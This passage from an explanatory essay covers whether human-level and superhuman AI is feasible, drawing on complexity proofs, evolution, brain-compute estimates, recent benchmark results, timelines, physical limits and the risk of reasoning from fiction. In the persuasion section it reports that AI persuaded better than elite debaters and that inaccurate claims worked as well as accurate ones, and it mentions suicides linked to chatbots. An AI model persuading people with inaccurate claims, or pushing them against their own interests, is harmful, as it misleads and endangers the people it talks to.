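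2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She runs it on the strings as if they were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. She tests the resulting program on fresh strings. If it clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. She has now quickly solved a problem that has no fast solution, so her fast method cannot exist.

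van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will differ from people in a vast number of situations. They add that engineers could not avoid the problem by modelling one mental ability at a time, since assembling the parts would be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap between the second step and the fourth. The strings and labels can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. The contradiction therefore arises only if Dr. Ingenia's method works on all such patterns, but she needs it to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess.

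If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also work for recognising the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, yet computers have learned to do that. It would even apply to learning whether a picture is brighter than average. A problem can be intractable in general while many particular cases are easy. Learning methods succeed on particular cases because their built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, suit the data. For example, the design of the networks that first did well on ImageNet included the assumption that nearby pixels belong together.

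A defender could reply that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and that the task may no longer be interesting if they don't. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this hardly shows that human intelligence is out of reach.

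The proof also concerns human-like behaviour, which is different from human-level performance. A chess program could fail Dr. Ingenia's test by always finding better moves than a person would.

Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the proof. He doesn't claim to show that machine learning will reach human level, and he agrees that nobody has proved this inevitable. The proof now amounts to a theorem about general-purpose learning and an apparent barrier to human-level AI.

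His 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human language is intractable for any physical process, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so the argument doesn't apply to the theorem itself. But it does count against the broader claim that creating human cognition is intractable by any method, unless humans arose by extraordinary luck.

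### Was evolution lucky?

Several writers have argued from evolution that human-level AI is possible and fairly close. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so in 1976, comparing brains to the birds, bats and insects that preceded aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers can probably produce it too, before long.

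Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, in a universe large enough for this to happen somewhere. In both cases, everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, they cannot tell from that fact alone whether its evolution was easy or almost impossible.

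The selection effect weakens the inference from the brain's existence to an easy route to human-level AI. It doesn't affect the case that human-level AI is possible, because a single success proves possibility, however lucky it was.

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for the effect. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people exist. Heads creates 10 people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates 1,000, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman finds she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as if someone had picked her at random from the people who exist. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 per cent after tails, so she gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, she also counts her own existence as evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from her room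 number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

With self-indication, the existence of humans favours the easy evolution of intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom admit that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little data may seem objectionable. With self-sampling alone, human existence is no evidence either way, so the answer depends on details of the evolutionary record that the selection effect could not have guaranteed.

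Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, provides such details. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but not necessarily in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities independently of humans. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a simple nervous system to this level therefore doesn't seem to take extraordinary luck.

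The evidence has gaps below and above that range. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the evolution of the first nervous system could still have been a very unlikely event. No other living species has reached human level, but this is hard to interpret because humans may have driven out their closest rivals. An octopus brain might also work in a way that could never develop into anything like a human brain.

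The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed before their habitable time *T* runs out, the share that have finished by *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, with roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left. If intelligence takes seven hard steps to evolve, only about a fifth of the planets where it evolves would have produced it this early, and if it takes 20, only about 1 in 80 would have. The Earth's history therefore fits a few hard steps much better than dozens. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines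 split, but it cannot show how hard each step was. The physicist Brandon Carter took the fairly late arrival of intelligence in the Earth's habitable period as a sign that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this conclusion and uses the case to show that even widely cited arguments for feasibility need careful checking. If the hard part of designing a mind lies in what evolved after the first nervous systems, the evidence from animals is the most useful for AI. It does not settle whether engineers can discover what evolution produced.

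### Estimating the brain's computation

Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI might need. The best-known estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals on. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

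Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 already exceeded the top of his estimated range, yet nobody could make it think like a person. If his estimate is roughly right, something other than processing speed was missing.

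His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to include the computation needed for learning. Her draft report of the same year, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For one estimate, she multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the roughly one billion seconds a person has lived by age 32, which gives 10²⁴ operations. For another, she added up the computation in every nervous system in evolutionary history and got about 10⁴¹. Other estimates, based on how neural networks learn, fell between these two. She combined them with forecasts of computer prices and spending to get a median date of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

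The evolutionary figure is especially uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest computer at the time performed 10¹⁶. They thought engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since a programmer can select directly for intelligence and doesn't have to evolve immune systems. But they could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

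Yudkowsky criticised the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use their operations differently, so an equal number of operations doesn't imply an equal result. He compared the method to noticing that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting that human-level AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the estimates were more useful for setting rough bounds on the date than for choosing a particular year.

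Later events mostly support Yudkowsky's point about method. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. GPT-4 could state more facts than any person but failed at many tasks that people find easy. Karnofsky's defence is also reasonable, because the estimates still limit the date somewhat, even though the highest is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, for example, they would cross that range in about 28 years. The brain estimates resemble the calculation for an enlarged swan, which gave roughly the right engine power for the Wright Flyer but no method for steering it.

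### What machines already do

When a machine already performs a task, we don't need an analogy with the brain to show that machines can do it. The machine also proves that people can build one. By late 2026, AI systems could do many kinds of work that forecasters once had to argue about indirectly.

One test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored below 1 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing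 what the model keeps in view.

Both scores were reported on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show progress over time. The lower score is better for comparing models, because every model can use the same harness, but the higher one is better evidence of what a machine can do, since a harness is part of the machine. The foundation doesn't claim that the model has human-level general intelligence.

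The top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score on it was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and that Epoch now considers the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the benchmark in between and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43. The problems also have definite answers that a computer can check, and solving them is a different skill from choosing a worthwhile research question.

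The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, but METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate many employers would not accept from a person.

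Open-ended work remains harder to assess. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that a system can do all the engineering for a project and still not produce research that experts accept.

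These results do not prove human-level AI, because machines can succeed at many separate tasks without being able to do the whole range of human work. The brain is still the main evidence that physics permits a machine to do the remaining tasks.

### When forecasters expect it

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't establish when AI will reach that level, just as the Sun showed that fusion was possible but not when a fusion power plant would be built. Forecasters' estimates for human-level AI still differ by decades.

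*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of human-level AI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, although this is a rough estimate because the two medians may come from different experts.

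In July 2026, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, was October 2032. Its definition is different, and includes assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to identify the machine.

Many of the shorter forecasts rely on the trend in task length. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings, so at that rate AI systems would reach it by the second half of 2028. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond what METR can currently measure and that it holds outside software.

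The experts' later dates could be right if progress slows, or if work without clear measures of success takes much longer to automate. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

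## AI beyond the human level: physical limits without a natural precedent

The human brain is a natural precedent for AI only up to the human level. No known creature has far greater general intelligence than people, so an AI system with such intelligence would be physically permitted but unprecedented, like the space rocket in 1903. The case that it could be built has to rest on calculation or partial precedents.

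People who discuss superhuman AI often treat three claims as one. The mildest is that AI could be somewhat better than people, for instance by doing a good engineer's work in a tenth of the time. A much larger claim is that it could be far better than people at most things. The largest is that it could produce any technology physics permits. Evidence for the mildest claim does little to support the largest.

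### Partial precedents

People differ greatly in ability, although their brains have much the same structure. The mathematician John von Neumann did important work in quantum theory, economics and computing, and as far as anyone knows he had an ordinary human brain. Fairly small differences between brains can therefore lead to large differences in ability. Even von Neumann's brain was probably not near a physical limit, since human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a body can get from food, constraints that don't apply to computers.

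One way to measure the human range is by how long machines take to cross it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites the researcher Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* gives about two decades for backgammon. Go programs had improved gradually for years before one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Progress in Go looked much faster than in the other two games because, only six months before that match, the best programs had never won a fair game against a professional.

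The gap between a beginner and a champion is wide, since it takes engineers decades to cross. But much of it comes from practice, so these figures are weak evidence about differences between brains. Human variation makes it very likely that something a little better than the best people is possible, but we cannot infer from it how much further ability could go.

Organisations can already do things no individual could, such as design every part of a modern airliner. An AI company could go further, because it can copy a trained model cheaply. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a million von Neumanns working together at machine speed. This argument needs only human-level AI and enough computers, and it supports the second claim for any work that divides into parts. Some work, such as playing chess, doesn't divide this way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then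 the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

In some narrow fields, machines are far better than the best people. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying any human games. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, it needed less than 24 hours of training to beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. Even after centuries of human study, the best players were far from the limit of how well chess can be played.

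AlphaZero could learn by playing millions of games against itself, but nobody can learn medicine that way. Great skill can make up for a surprisingly large disadvantage, but not for every disadvantage. A commenter on *Why I'm sceptical of foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in AI ability) asks whether any chess program could beat an average player who starts with one or two extra queens. Versions of Leela trained for such games do beat many club players after giving up a queen, at least in fast games.

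Yudkowsky and Soares use aircraft as a precedent for outdoing nature. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* notes that aircraft can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest. Evolution can therefore stop far short of what physics allows, even for an ability that animals have had for hundreds of millions of years. But load and speed are easy to measure, while intelligence has no agreed unit. Birds can also still do things that airliners can't, such as land on a branch and find their own food. We therefore can't infer from aircraft how far a machine could surpass people, or at which tasks.

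### How much computation physics allows

Calculation gives firmer answers about computing hardware. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and light travels three million times as fast. A nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could in principle send signals across itself as quickly as a brain does. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that the speed of light also limits very large computers, because signals take longer to cross them.

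Heat sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*E* = *k*ᴮ*T* ln 2

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that used 20 watts, like the brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

This is a number of bit erasures, and a single arithmetic operation can erase many bits. An ordinary circuit uses over a thousand logic gates to multiply two 16-bit numbers, and most gates lose information because they take in two bits and put out one. If each multiplication erases a thousand bits, 20 watts allows 7 × 10¹⁸ multiplications per second, which is 7,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. Treating each erasure as a whole operation would give a ratio of seven million.

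A reversible computer could release less heat than this, because it keeps enough information to run backwards and so does not have to erase bits at every step. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way, though this takes extra memory and steps. Drexler and Merkle later estimated that a reversible computer could release 10,000 times less heat per operation than the design in *Nanosystems*, but their analysis was less cautious than the book's. Today's chips are far from either kind of limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

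Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with energy *E* needs a time of at least *h*/4*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant, to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. If a computer of mass *m* could use all its mass as energy, it could therefore perform at most

4*mc*²/*h*

operations per second. For one kilogram this is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, the limit that the physicist Seth Lloyd published in 2000. In 1962 Hans Bremermann had used a simpler argument to get a quarter of that, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

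A one-litre computer at Lloyd's limit would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, and nobody knows how to build or program one. The limits of Bremermann and Lloyd are physical barriers, but they are too high to affect any machine engineers can now plan. A computer could perform vastly more operations than a brain without exceeding them, but the limits are no guide to turning those operations into better decisions.

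### Where more computation stops helping

The time needed to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that extra speed helps little. Suppose a planning problem takes twice as long to solve for every item added to it. Going from 10¹⁵ operations per second to Lloyd's limit would make a computer more than 10³⁵ times faster, but it could handle only 118 more items in the same time. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many important problems cannot be solved by any method that avoids this kind of growth.

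Physical limits on computation are a greater obstacle to perfect answers than to superhuman ones. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would need about 10¹⁰² times the age of the universe to visit them all. The program that beat Lee Sedol examined a minute fraction of them, because it only had to find better moves than he did.

Chaotic systems can be predicted only so far ahead. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the smallest movements of the air grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends a weather forecast by less than the one before. He put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks, though meteorologists still debate the figure. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues more generally that any forecaster has to simplify the world, and that the resulting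 errors accumulate until the forecast is useless. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that predictions of a human brain's behaviour have a limit of this kind.

Wolfram suspects that many systems with very simple rules are as computationally sophisticated as anything else in the universe. If he is right, the lack of shortcuts he describes would limit a superhuman mind too.

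However, controlling a system often requires much less than predicting it. A robot can balance even a chaotic double pendulum upright by correcting it many times a second.

Missing data limits what any intelligence can work out, even in a perfectly orderly world. An astronomer can calculate where Mars was on a night in 400 BC, but no amount of intelligence can recover a conversation from that night if it left no trace.

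### Are people already near the ceiling?

If people already do a task about as well as the available information allows, a superhuman mind could not do it much better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some important tasks are like this. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, as quoted by a reader on their site AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

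In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. More computation directly removes only the computational limits, and he argues that most tasks are not like chess. BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes the limits on forecasting and persuasion to "irreducible error", which remains however good the method is.

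The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how such a floor works. If an event has a probability *p* and a forecaster gives it a probability *q*, her average squared error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Better judgment can reduce the first term to zero, but not the second. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 60 per cent will score 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, will score 0.21. If people's forecasts are usually that close, a perfect AI forecaster would score only slightly better than they do.

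But nobody knows the true probability of an election result, so nobody can tell how close people are to the floor. *AI is not normal technology* makes this objection and cites protein structure prediction as a task where people had stopped improving well short of what was possible. The floor also depends on the information available, since a forecaster with private polls faces less uncertainty than one without them.

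In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become so capable that calculations about what it cannot do no longer matter. Self-improvement might reduce an AI forecaster's error to the minimum possible with the available information, but reducing it further would still take new information.

After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI is not normal technology*, by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Tools may therefore not keep people competitive with AI for long, although Narayanan would answer that chess is the exception.

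### The evidence on persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against trained persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

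The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
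|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment. Before coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points. The debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

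The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to short replies at human speed. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver.

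The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

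These results refute the idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion in text, but they do not meet the exact terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's self-interest. Giving up part of a £1 bonus costs the giver very little, and many people are glad to help children.

The study also didn't test the kind of human opponent Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, such as a team with a file of prepared facts to paste. The persuaders wrote alone, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text. The AI only tied with the debaters when it worked at human speed, so a team with prepared facts might close much of the gap.

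*AI is not normal technology* mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. Suicide is a much clearer case of acting against one's interests, but these cases cannot show how much the chatbot contributed or whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person. A controlled test with serious stakes would be hard to run ethically.

### The evidence on forecasting

The forecasting prediction has held up better. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute finds that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public but trail superforecasters by about 20 per cent. The essay equates that gap to about a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute's straight-line projection shows models matching superforecasters by mid-2027.

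If AI only matched trained people, that would not refute the prediction that it will not *meaningfully outperform* them. The projection cannot settle whether the prediction is right either, because if there is a floor, scores should improve steadily and then level off as they approach it. The institute's benchmark also includes questions about share prices and the weather, so a good overall score might not reflect skill at geopolitics. A proper test would compare AI with teams of superforecasters using simple tools, on hundreds of geopolitical questions.

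### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whether AI could produce any technology that physics permits depends partly on how quickly it could learn what works. Deutsch holds that every permitted technology is achievable given the right knowledge. But people have gained much of their knowledge from experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks.

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thinking and one of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed the nine years would shrink to about eight hours, but the project would still take just over a year. To finish much sooner, the AI would need fewer experiments or quicker ones.

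Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI probably would not need many experiments. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes this kind of engineering as mostly a cognitive challenge and gives their view that testing need not take long. This is plausible up to a point. If better reasoning eliminated nine in ten experiments, the same project would take about five weeks. An AI could also choose cautious designs, as in exploratory engineering, so that fewer fail. Because molecular machines would be small and fast, it could run many quick tests at once.

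DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is some of the best evidence for the view in *AI is not normal technology*. According to the paper, people had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90. Biologists can now often look up a predicted shape instead of spending months measuring it. But AlphaFold learned to make these predictions from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over about five decades.

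Calculations have been less accurate where there was less data to learn from. Computer simulations wrongly predicted early ignition at the National Ignition Facility. Calculations also predicted the wrong result in the carbon-placing experiments in Ottawa, where the difference between the two bond energies was close to the error of good chemical calculations. A more capable AI might have predicted the result correctly, but the company's researchers had to run the experiment to learn it.

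Some experiments are slow because they measure something that happens slowly. A trial of whether a drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years, unless doctors already understand the disease well enough to predict survival from an earlier sign. Running a hundred such trials at once doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that early superhuman AI might not be able to build Drexler's machines even if they are physically possible, though their best guess is that it would succeed. Their argument is strongest where the relevant laws are well known and tests are quick, and much weaker for medicine or for projects that need huge amounts of material. Superhuman AI might also produce few surprises in a well-understood field. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that the physics of energy production is so constrained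 that people would have at least considered anything a superintelligence built to produce energy, even a fusion plant.

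## Science fiction as evidence about future technology

Thinking machines were common in films and novels long before anyone could build one. When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He called the mistake behind such replies generalisation from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the real world from events in stories.

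Other people make the opposite mistake and reject a technology because it sounds like science fiction. A technology's appearance in a story is very weak evidence about whether it will exist.

### Why a story is a poor forecast

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky begins with storytellers' need to entertain. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Bostrom added that this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch.

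Writers can also settle a question of fact to suit the plot. In Asimov's short story "Everest", no climber can reach the summit because Martians live on the mountain. According to Big Issue, the story came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit.

A novelist also has to choose one outcome and fill in details as small as the colour of a character's earrings, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes or admit that she does not know.

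A story can affect people's reasoning even if they don't believe it. People who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the fictional nuclear war. Yet when Yudkowsky asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, some object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical case. He once did something similar in an argument about brain–computer interfaces, when he defended the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by pointing out that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional. Vinge's choices as an author are at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

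Yudkowsky also argues that fiction distorts people's estimates directly. He says that a glimpse of a single word can influence a judgment, and asks how much harm a two-hour film might do. The evidence is mixed. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, but other laboratories could not reproduce the results of several well-known experiments on subtler kinds of influence.

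His point about where a discussion starts does not depend on those experiments. Each bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds. If a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ in favour, it takes 98 bits of evidence to raise them to 1 to 4, but only five more to raise them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed to justify considering the scenario at all, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

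### Why detail is misleading

Suppose a story about the future contains five independent details, and a forecaster gives each of them a 70 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that all five come true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The story as a whole will probably turn out false, even though each detail is probably true. The details of a well-made story often support each other, which raises the probability that the whole story is true. But that probability can never exceed 70 per cent, the probability of a single detail, because a whole story cannot be more probable than any one of its parts.

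Extra detail often makes a story feel more probable because it makes the story easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

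The same calculation shows why it is a mistake to reject a technology along with the story around it. A reader may be right to give the whole story a probability of 17 per cent and still have reason to give one of its machines a probability of 70 per cent.

### "That sounds like science fiction"

Bayes' theorem shows how little a technology's appearance in fiction should change a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that people are discussing 1,000 proposed technologies, of which 200 are feasible. Science fiction writers have used 90 per cent of the feasible ones and 80 per cent of the others, or 180 and 640. The chance that a technology from fiction is feasible is therefore

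180 ÷ (180 + 640) ≈ 22%

A forecaster would have said 20 per cent before learning that the technology appears in fiction, so learning this changes her estimate by only two percentage points.

Writers would have to use 90 per cent of the feasible technologies but only about 6 per cent of the infeasible ones for the news to raise her estimate to 80 per cent. They would have to use 80 per cent of the infeasible technologies but fewer than 7 per cent of the feasible ones for it to lower her estimate to 2 per cent. Neither pattern is plausible, since science fiction is full of both spacecraft and time machines.

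With these figures, a technology that no writer had used would have an 11 per cent chance of being feasible. That is a larger change, but such technologies are rare, and a new idea may be missing from fiction only because nobody had thought of it.

### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) contains one of the most impressive predictions in fiction. In it, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and the great powers fight a war with atomic bombs in the 1950s. Wells took the underlying idea from the chemist Frederick Soddy, whose popular book explained that radioactive atoms contain huge amounts of energy but release it slowly. Many of Wells's details were wrong. For example, his bombs keep exploding for weeks, whereas a real one releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second.

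In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". This was reasonable given the methods he knew. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than one proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it produced.

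In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and set out to prove Rutherford wrong. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, dates Szilard's answer to 12 September 1933, as he waited to cross Southampton Row. He was thinking about the neutron, discovered the year before, which nuclei do not repel because it has no electric charge. If an element gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of neutrons could double at every step. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, so the small amount of energy needed to start the reaction would hardly matter.

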